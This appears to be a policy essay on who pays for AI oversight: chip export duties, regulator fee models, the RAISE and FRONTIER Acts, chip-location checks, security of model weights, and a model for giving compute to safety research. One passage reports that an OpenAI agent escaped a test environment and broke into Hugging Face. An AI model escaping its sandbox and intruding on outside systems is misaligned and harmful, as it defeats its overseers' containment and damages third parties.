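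A flat 25 percent charge is a crude way to compensate the public for the risk of these sales, because it depends on the price of the chip and does not vary with the buyer. Ten thousand H200s are enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months, and at $30,000 each they bring in $75 million of duty. If selling them adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage, the expected harm is $10 million, and the duty more than covers it. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 million, and the duty falls $25 million short.

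The charge also has only a weak link to security spending. Tariff revenue goes into the general budget. The Bureau of Industry and Security was due to receive at least $10 million to enforce the chip controls in the 2026 budget year, a small fraction of what the charge could raise.

Some evidence suggests that the wish for revenue shaped policy. The Congressional Research Service quotes press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the chips are tested in the United States so that the government can collect its 25 percent. But $840 million is less than 0.02 percent of what the federal government collects in a year, too little to explain a major change in security policy. President Trump had other reasons, including diplomacy with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American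 technology industry. The Straits Times reports that the administration never agreed to sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, even though they would have raised more money per chip.

The temptation to allow sales for the revenue would grow as sales grew. If Beijing allowed the imports and sales reached $40 billion a year, the charge would raise $10 billion, and a president who wanted to stop the sales for security reasons would have to replace that money. Congress may have banned licence fees to keep revenue from influencing export licensing. If the ban was not meant to do that, Congress could pass a law on how far officials may take revenue into account, the Congressional Research Service suggests.

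## Who pays for licensing, verification and security

The 25 percent charge goes into the general budget, so it does not directly pay the officials who decide on licences. Governments fund that work in other ways. How they fund it affects fairness, and can also determine how many staff a licensing office has, how quickly it answers, and how much it depends on the companies it supervises. Restrictions also need people to check that companies comply, and guards and engineers to stop foreign states from stealing chips and models. Companies pay for much of this work directly, so that spending never appears in a government budget.

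### Four ways to fund a licensing office

Taxpayers fund the licensing of dual-use exports, including AI chips, because the ban on licence fees prevents the Bureau of Industry and Security from billing exporters. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million in each fiscal year from 2023 to 2025, which is less than Nvidia takes in during four hours at its late-2026 rate of sales.

Tax funding keeps licences cheap for small exporters, but the budget does not grow with the workload. The bureau's funding stayed flat for those three years while its chip rules became much more complicated. Understaffing delays licences, which costs exporters money. If $100 million of finished chips wait an extra month for a licence and the exporter borrows at 8 percent, the delay costs about $670,000, enough to pay two or three licensing officers for a year.

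Companies that make or export weapons pay the State Department to register each year, even if they sell only at home. Since January 2025 the fee has been $3,000 for a company that received no export approvals in the past year and $4,000 for one that received up to five. A company with more than five pays $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval beyond the fifth, so one with 100 approvals owes $108,500. The system charges heavy users more without requiring officials to record their hours.

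Whether a company pays can depend on which export control list its product is on. When most commercial satellites moved from the munitions rules to the dual-use rules in 2014, a manufacturer with no other products on the munitions list no longer had to register and pay the fee. The government still had to review its exports, but taxpayers now covered the cost.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress approved a budget of $971.5 million and excluded $152.6 million of activities from the recovery requirement, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). After small billing adjustments, the NRC has to collect $818.8 million, or 84 percent of its budget.

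It does this through hourly and annual fees. Applicants and licence holders pay $337 for each hour staff spend on their case, which should bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees cover the other $630.6 million. Each of the 95 operating power reactors pays $5.554 million, plus $325,000 for the regulation of spent fuel and closed reactors, or $5.879 million in all. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time would pay about 75 cents per megawatt-hour, a small part of the price of electricity.

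Less than half of the NRC's hourly rate covers the pay of staff who work directly on licensing and inspection. The rest covers their support and overheads such as offices and computers. The NRC sets the rate by dividing the total of these costs, $788.9 million, by the 2.34 million hours that these staff are expected to work. The rate that applicants pay rose from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because many staff resigned, which left fewer hours to spread the overheads across.

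A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, gives applicants with advanced reactor designs a lower hourly rate, now $154. The rate covers the direct pay of reactor-safety staff but no overheads. In an example from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule* (2025), about $9 million of review work costs just over $4 million at the reduced rate. Congress excluded $19.4 million of overheads from fee recovery in 2026, so taxpayers pay for the discount rather than the operators of other reactors. Taxpayers also fund the NRC's work on export licences, for which it charges no fee.

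New York will apply a similar idea to AI. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the final wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Department of Financial Services will charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share.

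The act does not define "pro rata", and the definition affects how much each developer owes. In a hypothetical case, the work costs $10 million a year and is funded by five developers with total revenue of $200 billion. If they pay equal shares, each owes $2 million. If they pay in proportion to revenue, a developer with $100 billion owes $5 million and one with $5 billion owes $250,000. The department could also divide the cost by training compute, which would charge the most to the developers whose models probably need the most attention.

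The same department already charges insurers for the cost of regulating them, under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 206. Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. Each insurer's share is proportional to the premiums it collects in New York. The closest equivalent for AI would be revenue from customers in the state, although a company that sells through a cloud provider may not know where its users are.

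| Office | Who pays | Basis of the charge | If the office needs more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Taxpayers | None | Congress must vote more money |
| State Department, munitions | Registered companies, with taxpayers | Flat fee, plus a charge above five approvals | Officials must change the fee rule or Congress must add money |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly licence holders | Hours of work and annual fees | Congress must approve the budget, then fees rise |
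| New York's RAISE office | Large AI developers | Pro rata, with no formula in the act | The developers' shares rise |

New York's office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report from September 2026, describes the appointment of the office's first full-time employee. Some of the testing will have separate funding. A university centre that will evaluate advanced models and help review developers' safety plans has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

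### The case for fees and the main objections

The usual argument for fees is that supervision is part of the cost of running a risky business. If taxpayers fund it, they subsidise the companies that make it necessary. Fees also let the budget grow with the industry. A developer that releases four frontier models a year creates more supervisory work than one that releases a single model, and under an hourly charge it automatically pays more.

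Fees can also discourage behaviour that a regulator wants. The NRC bills companies for discussions before they apply, so they have a reason to ask fewer questions. An AI regulator would probably want developers to report unexpected test results as soon as possible. It would be better to fund those conversations through an annual levy than to charge for each one.

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, shows how fees can contribute. It was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. Some banks could also choose their regulator, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished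 the office.

AI regulators would have even fewer payers. If five developers split the budget equally, each would pay 20 percent, and if one left, the others' bills would rise by 25 percent. When one of 95 reactors closes, the annual fee for the rest rises by only about 1 percent. There are fewer payers than reactors, however, because one company can run several. Constellation, the largest operator, runs about 21, so it pays roughly $120 million in annual fees, or 15 percent of what the NRC recovers.

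The best protection is to ensure that the payer cannot take its money elsewhere. A reactor owner cannot choose another federal regulator, and Congress rather than the industry sets the NRC's budget. A developer could in theory avoid New York's small levy by staying out of the state, but it would lose a large market. The risk would be greater if several countries competed to host AI companies and each regulator depended on their fees.

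Tax funding does not prevent capture either. Nvidia paid the Bureau of Industry and Security no licence fees and still lobbied successfully for permission to sell the H200 to China. Companies can pressure a tax-funded regulator through the president or the members of Congress who approve its budget. Fees give companies another way to influence officials, but ending them would leave these routes open.

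The other common objection is that fees keep new companies out. An applicant for a reactor licence pays hourly review fees for years before it sells any electricity, while an established operator can pay from its revenue. The reduced rate for advanced reactors is a response to this problem. The NRC has also capped many service fees at fixed amounts, so applicants know the maximum in advance. Because annual fees have to cover whatever service fees do not, operators of existing reactors would normally pay any review costs above the cap.

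Fees may be a fairly small part of the barrier, though. The reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design approval. Cutting a $9 million review bill to $4 million would have saved it about 1 percent of that amount. The evidence required and the length of the review probably discourage more companies than the reviewer's hourly fee does.

The same is likely true of frontier AI. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A $2 million levy would add 1.4 percent to that. A developer with little revenue might struggle to pay it, but a revenue-based levy or an exemption would solve this more cheaply than tax funding for all developers.

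### How the federal bills divide the cost

Members of Congress have proposed several AI laws that would combine government supervision with private checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan in July 2026, is the clearest about who pays. Its July text divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who pays |
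|---|---|
| Registering developers and keeping the register | Large developers, through a fee |
| Annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan | Large developers, which hire the auditor |
| Continuing assessment of whether the plan is good enough | Very large developers, which hire a licensed verifier |
| Writing rules, licensing verifiers and reading incident reports | Taxpayers, since the fee covers registration only |
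| Annual study of the market for verifiers | Taxpayers, through the Government Accountability Office |

The fee would raise little. A few employees can keep a list of perhaps a dozen companies, but judging whether a verifier understands biological weapons requires expensive specialists. None of the nine sections listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) provides money, so the new office would depend on separate budget decisions.

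Private verifiers would probably cost developers more than the register would. Suppose a verifier assigns 20 people to one company and charges the NRC's rate of $337 an hour. If each person works the 1,481 productive hours a year that the NRC assumes, the bill is about $10 million a year. A developer counts as very large only if it spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, an average of $3.3 billion a year, so the verifier would add about 0.3 percent to that minimum. Specialists in frontier AI may charge several times the NRC's rate, but the cost would still be modest for these companies.

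Capture is a greater danger here than with a compulsory levy, because the developer chooses whom to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. A strict verifier could likewise lose its client to a more lenient one.

The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. An auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But verifiers still have an incentive to please developers who might hire them again. The government could weaken that incentive by assigning verifiers itself and charging developers for the work.

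The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. This would lower the price of verification, since verifiers would need less insurance, and more of them might enter the market. Victims of a careless assessment would bear their own losses unless they could recover them from the developer.

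Developers may have to pay for outside auditors before Congress acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. It also compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models.

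The MONITOR Act would go furthest on licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approving models would take far more staff time than keeping a register, so the regulator's funding would matter more. A flat registration fee would cover little of the cost. Hourly fees could cover it, but developers would also pay for the regulator's own delays, which NRC applicants have complained about for years.

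Lawmakers have proposed using taxes to pay for government testing. A draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At the NRC's full hourly rate, $100 million would pay for about 200 staff. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by September.

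The Trump administration has considered a model in which the industry would have a larger role. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report about a possible AI watchdog based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by fees and fines from its members. FINRA can pay higher salaries than the government, and doing the same would help an AI regulator compete for engineers. But FINRA's members also elect part of its board, so under this model AI companies would both fund their regulator and elect some of its board members.

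### How thresholds spare small firms

Most of these laws exempt small companies in two steps. The 10^26 threshold excludes almost every start-up and university, and the most expensive duties apply only to developers above a certain size. California and New York both set that size at more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

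Smaller frontier developers in New York must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They do not have to register, publish a safety framework or pay the levy. Large developers therefore also pay for officials to handle their smaller competitors' incident reports. This subsidy is probably small, because few companies count as frontier developers but not as large ones.

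The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending, measured over three years.

| Category in the July text | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company has to pass both tests. A laboratory that has raised $6 billion from investors, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would be exempt from the large-developer duties in New York and under the FRONTIER Act, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a company with millions of customers. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spent $300 million on one frontier model would be a large developer in New York but not under the federal bill.

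New York originally planned to use a test based on compute spending, but Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers agreed to replace it with the revenue threshold to match California, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford a levy, while compute spending is probably a better measure of the risk its models create. A law could use compute to decide who has safety duties and revenue to decide who pays for the regulator.

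All of these laws count a company together with its affiliates, so a large group cannot avoid them by training models in a small subsidiary. A sharp threshold still creates a jump in costs. If developers split a $10 million budget equally, a sixth developer whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe $1.7 million, or 0.3 percent of its revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue, it would owe about $25,000. A revenue-based levy therefore needs a threshold mainly to save paperwork.

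### The Chip Security Act and the cost of checking location

The Chip Security Act would make exporters add security checks to the sale of advanced AI chips. These might include on-site audits, legal statements or a way to locate a chip. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over 2026 to 2031.

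The $2.4 million a year pays for ten additional employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at an average of $240,000 each. It covers their pay but not a share of the bureau's overheads. Ten people at the NRC's full hourly rate would cost about $5 million a year. The lower figure may still be right here, because hiring ten more people does not require another director or a new headquarters.

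The estimate covers very little of the cost to companies. US law requires the Congressional Budget Office to report when a bill imposes a mandate (a legal duty) that would cost the private sector more than a set threshold, which is $214 million in 2026. Exporters already need a licence for these chips and are not entitled to one, so the office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate. It counts only the duty of companies without licences to answer requests for information, which it expects to cost less than the threshold.

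The official estimate rests on a reasonable reading of the law, but it leaves out the largest costs. If the security checks added $30 to the cost of each chip and companies exported a million chips a year, the checks would cost $30 million annually, more than 12 times the government's spending. The estimate would be the same if the checks added $300 per chip, because it does not count this cost. It also omits delays, the cost to foreign data centres of being audited, and sales lost to customers who do not want a chip that reports its location.

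Lost sales could be the largest of these costs. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. Buyers in other countries may have similar fears, and a competitor could advertise that its chips have no such controls.

Checking a chip's location can be cheap. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed timing a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

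If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the answer after 15 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is about 1,900 kilometres away. Slow networks and indirect cables can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. An owner could still cheat by extracting the secret key and using it in another device, so the method depends on how well the chip protects the key.

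Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Existing chips can therefore support at least some checks without new hardware. As a made-up example, if 100 servers around the world cost $20,000 each per year and checked a million chips, the cost would be $2 per chip per year. Even $20 would be tiny compared with the price of a $30,000 chip.

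Physical inspections cost more, and their cost per chip is highest at small sites. Two inspectors who spend a week at a data centre would cost about $27,000 at the NRC's rate, before travel. That is 27 cents per chip at a site with 100,000 chips and $36 at a site with 750. Inspectors could visit small sites at random instead of every year, although a smuggler might then split its chips among many small sites.

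Devices that inspect a chip's calculations could cost far more if they slow the chip down. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster whose hardware costs $800 million a year, a 2 percent slowdown would waste $16 million of capacity annually. A government could ask for location checks now without knowing whether it could afford to verify what the chips were doing.

### Guards, spies and the enemy-state exemption

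Security against theft matters for compute restrictions because whoever steals a trained model gets the result of a training run without needing the chips. A state that cannot buy enough compute therefore has a strong reason to steal model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Nuclear regulators have long had an answer to how much protection a private company should pay for.

The NRC requires operators to defend reactors against a defined level of attack, called the design basis threat. It includes well-armed and trained attackers, help from a plant employee, and cyberattacks. The exact details are secret. Operators must generally have at least ten armed responders available at all times. The NRC tests the guards with mock assaults, normally every three years.

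Under 10 CFR 50.13, nuclear plant operators need no special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1967 after a Florida resident argued that the planned Turkey Point reactors should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. A federal court upheld it the next year. The reasoning was that national defence is the government's job and that no utility could build a plant to survive every weapon an enemy might have.

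The line between the two is hard to draw because a terrorist group may have help from a state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics asked the NRC to make operators defend against hijacked aircraft. The NRC refused to include such attacks in the design basis threat, partly because private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop an aircraft. The government pays to keep hijacked aircraft away, but the NRC did require operators to plan, at their own expense, for the fires and damage that a crash might cause.

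Operators' own security costs are still high. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, has reported that American plants employ roughly 9,000 security officers and spent more than $2 billion on additional security in the years after 2001. With about 60 sites, that is about 150 officers per site. At an assumed $150,000 per officer for pay, training and equipment, a site would spend about $22 million a year on guards. For a site with one reactor, that is almost four times its annual fees to the NRC.

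Taxpayers pay for much stronger protection at the sites that build and maintain nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration spends roughly $1 billion a year on physical security and related work at its eight sites, an average of about $125 million per site. The comparison is crude because some of these sites are very large, but it gives an idea of what a higher standard might cost.

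AI laws have not set an equivalent threat level. The RAISE Act makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement. Neither specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop, so a company could write an honest plan that would keep out ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security that could serve as a scale. The highest should stop the most important operations of the most capable states, such as one with about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the study, companies could not yet reach this level and would need help from the government's security agencies.

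There are few public estimates of the cost, but the nuclear figures help to show which parts would be expensive. The table applies them to the same 100,000-chip cluster, whose hardware costs $800 million a year.

| Measure at one data centre | Assumption | Annual cost | Share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards as at a commercial reactor | 150 officers at $150,000 | $22 million | 3% |
| Physical security as at a weapons site | Average of eight sites | $125 million | 16% |
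| Slower work because of isolation and encryption | 10% of computing capacity lost | $80 million | 10% |

A company of this size can afford guards, but losing computing capacity could cost it several times as much. The table leaves out the effect on staff. Engineers who cannot take laptops into the building, install software freely or work from home would develop models more slowly, and some would leave for a less secure competitor. Developers therefore have a reason to support strict rules that apply to everyone, even if none would adopt them alone.

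Security costs also depend on the number of sites. A company can train a model in one well-protected place, but it usually needs copies of the weights in many data centres to serve customers quickly. Securing 20 sites at $125 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Developers could save money by keeping their most dangerous models at a few sites, but those models would then be slower or less available to users.

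The enemy-state exemption fits AI less well than it fits reactors. A foreign army that bombs a reactor starts a war, and the threat of retaliation helps to deter such attacks. States routinely steal secrets without starting wars, often through computer networks that the victim's own employees run. The government cannot shield a company's software from attackers the way an air force can shield a power plant from bombers. If AI developers had the same exemption, there might be nobody protecting the weights from the attackers most likely to want them.

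Developers already have some reason to pay for security, because a thief could use their work to compete with them. But they do not bear the harm if a hostile state uses a stolen model as a weapon, so they will probably spend less than the public would want. A government could close the gap by requiring a higher standard, paying for it, or providing things that companies cannot buy, such as intelligence about planned attacks and background checks on staff.

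Weak security can also cost companies that had no say in the safeguards. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Lau and colleagues note that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. At first it had to investigate and repair the damage itself, although OpenAI had chosen the test's safeguards.

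## Whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety

Safety research uses the same chips as the rest of an AI developer's work. Researchers need them to test how models behave, to find out why they misbehave, and to run the systems that monitor models in use. If a government requires a developer to use more compute for safety, the developer has to take it from paying customers or from capability research, the work of building stronger models.

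Developers face this choice even if they order more chips. They commit to most of their compute well before they use it, so the supply is largely fixed in the short run. Even when new chips arrive, any that go to safety research could have gone to customers or to training.

Customers lose something either way. They get less service now if the compute comes from their share, or wait longer for better models if it comes from capability research.

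### Proposals for more safety compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, tentatively proposes requiring frontier developers to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

Inspectors would struggle to enforce the 25 percent minimum, because much research improves both safety and capability. The proposal would therefore make developers publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to build stronger models would be funding work it had to share with every competitor. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's real systems, since publication could reveal trade secrets. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once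 the rules worked.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slower progress rather than a particular division of compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two of work on alignment, making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei would also use the time for testing and for research into how models work inside, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors.

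Slowing capability research frees compute, but somebody still has to decide how to divide it between safety and customers. Existing commitments give little guidance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research. In 2023, however, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI.

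### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether taking compute for safety from customers or from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe more for each unit of service that customers lose. Gan's model covers a dangerous period of AI development, from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering until it outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI.

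At full speed, this stretch takes 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months. Capability research uses 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent.

A regulator then divides the compute to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the developer.

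Service rises with the square root of the compute that customers get, so the first chips are worth more to them than later ones. Suppose the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant. Service falls to 88.5 percent of its former level when customers keep 0.885², or 78 percent, of their original share. This leaves them with about 35 percent of all compute and raises the safety share from 5 to almost 15 percent.

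The danger in any month depends on how capable AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much the developer knows about safety:

monthly danger = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using AI of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability, no matter how slowly the developer takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both.

At the original 5 percent share, safety research adds enough knowledge to halve the danger of any given level of AI about every eight months. At almost 15 percent, the halving takes about six months. Tripling the compute has a modest effect because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

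### When customers are the cheaper source

Taking compute from research delays advances in capability, but taking it from customers does not. Halving research's share, for example, would postpone the end of the period from month 18 to month 22.

Taking compute from capability research delays AI progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches each dangerous level. But people also live with each level for longer, which adds danger. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so a percentage point of compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers.

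After the 18 months, capability research no longer needs its half of the compute, and how much the delay hurts customers depends on whether they can use that half. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent, and every month of delay postpones that gain. If they can't, perhaps because the developer set up those data centres for training, their share returns to only 45 percent, and they lose much less from a delay.

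The table compares the sources when safety already has almost 15 percent of compute. It sets the figures for customers at 100.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Service lost | Danger removed | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 168 | 125 | 74 |
| Research, if customers later get 45% of compute | 94 | 125 | 133 |

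Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for safety if customers would get 63.5 percent of compute once the frontier is finished. If customers would get more than that, they are the better source. If they would get less, capability research should give up compute too.

If the shares of compute stay constant, taking safety's compute from customers reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A plan that gives safety more compute at the start reduces it to 51 percent with the same loss of service. Safety gets more than a third of compute at first, and its share returns to 5 percent about halfway to the final level of capability. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

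Safety work at the start takes little service away from customers because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then. The findings also reduce the danger in every later month.

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's baseline assumes that researchers learn the same amount from each month of safety research. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before it could be best to increase safety's share of compute over time relative to the customers' share. An increase that large is plausible. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about today's problems, but that researchers learn a great deal from current models.

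The 70, 25 and 5 percent split would go much further than the plans in Gan's baseline. Capability research would lose nine-tenths of the compute Gan assumes it has, and customers would gain compute. By Gan's formula, the period would end about 15 months late, which exceeds the 12-month limit. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If so, the delay would be about 10 months.

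### Assumptions that change the answer

The probabilities in the model are assumed, not estimated. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent as an example and suggested that careful regulation might reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. The fall to 51 percent follows from these assumptions and is not evidence that safety research is that productive.

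Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the frontier is finished, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. In one test, the danger instead continues at its final level, reduced only by further safety knowledge. In that test, spending 14.5 percent of compute on safety leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

The initial level of risk does not affect which source of compute is cheaper. The break-even share is 63.5 percent whether the initial risk is 75, 25 or 5 percent. Gan's tests show that other assumptions matter a lot.

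| Assumption | Break-even customer share | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers if they later get more than this, otherwise research |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Safety research is one-tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of service | 106.5% | Research |
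| Extra service loses value faster | 239.9% | Research |
| Extra service loses value more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |

A break-even share above 100 percent means that research is cheaper however much compute customers can use later.

The larger research's starting share of compute, the less it loses proportionally by giving up one percentage point. Taking one point from a 65 percent share cuts research compute by 1.5 percent, while taking one from a 35 percent share cuts it by almost 3 percent. When research starts with more than about 64 percent, taking compute from research always does less harm than taking it from customers, at the baseline limit on lost service.

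Anthropic may be above that level. Gan uses the company's October 2026 registration statement, a document for investors, to calculate that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

However, the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and existing safety work. If these took 10 percentage points, capability research would have 63 percent, just below the level at which the answer changes. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. The better source of compute for safety may therefore differ between companies and from year to year.

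Evidence on demand gives a stronger reason to take compute from research rather than from customers. If customers pay what their last unit of service is worth to them, Gan's square-root formula implies an elasticity of demand of 2. Demirer and colleagues estimated only 1.11, and demand across the whole market is probably even less elastic in the short run. Customers would therefore lose more from each cut than Gan's baseline assumes. They may adapt better over several years, but the dangerous period in the model lasts only 18 months.

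Any of these plans would require better records than developers now keep. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but the figure covers one week and relies on approximate labels. If some of the work labelled as safety research also speeds up capability research, cutting the capability share will slow progress less than the regulator expects.

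### Who would pay in money

Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show whether customers or the developer's shareholders lose money. When customers "pay" in the model, they receive less service, and their bills may rise, fall or stay the same.

Suppose a rule requires every developer to do more safety research by cutting its customers' share of compute from 45 to 35 percent, and prices are free to adjust. Customers then get 22 percent less compute than they otherwise would. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the price rises 13 percent and developers' revenue falls about 12 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises 65 percent and revenue grows 29 percent, so the rule would make developers richer at their customers' expense.

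That outcome requires a rule covering all developers, because if only one were restricted, its customers could switch to a competitor. Subscribers on fixed prices might face tighter usage limits instead of higher bills.

If the compute comes from research, the developer can keep selling its current models as before, but it earns revenue from its next model later. Shareholders lose from this delay, and so do customers, who use weaker models in the meantime. If competitors do not have to slow down, shareholders could lose much more, because customers may leave for a better model. Gan models only one developer and represents competitors by the 12-month limit, so the results do not measure the loss from customers leaving.

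### How dearer compute affects safety

In Gan's model, a regulator decides how much compute goes to safety. Where no law sets a minimum, developers decide for themselves, and a restriction that makes compute more expensive can change their decision. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using an earlier model of a race between developers. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

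Two equations describe what the compute achieves:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

- p is the performance of the developer's AI, and s is its safety, measured as the odds that it causes no disaster.
- X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute the developer spends on performance and on safety.
- B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work.
- β is the percentage by which performance rises when performance compute rises by 1 percent.
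- α is the percentage by which safety rises when safety compute rises by 1 percent and performance stays the same.
- θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same.

If the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β. A higher price leads developers to buy less compute for both safety and capability research. Buying less safety compute makes their AI less safe, but buying less capability compute makes it less capable and therefore easier to make safe. The second effect is larger when θ > α/β.

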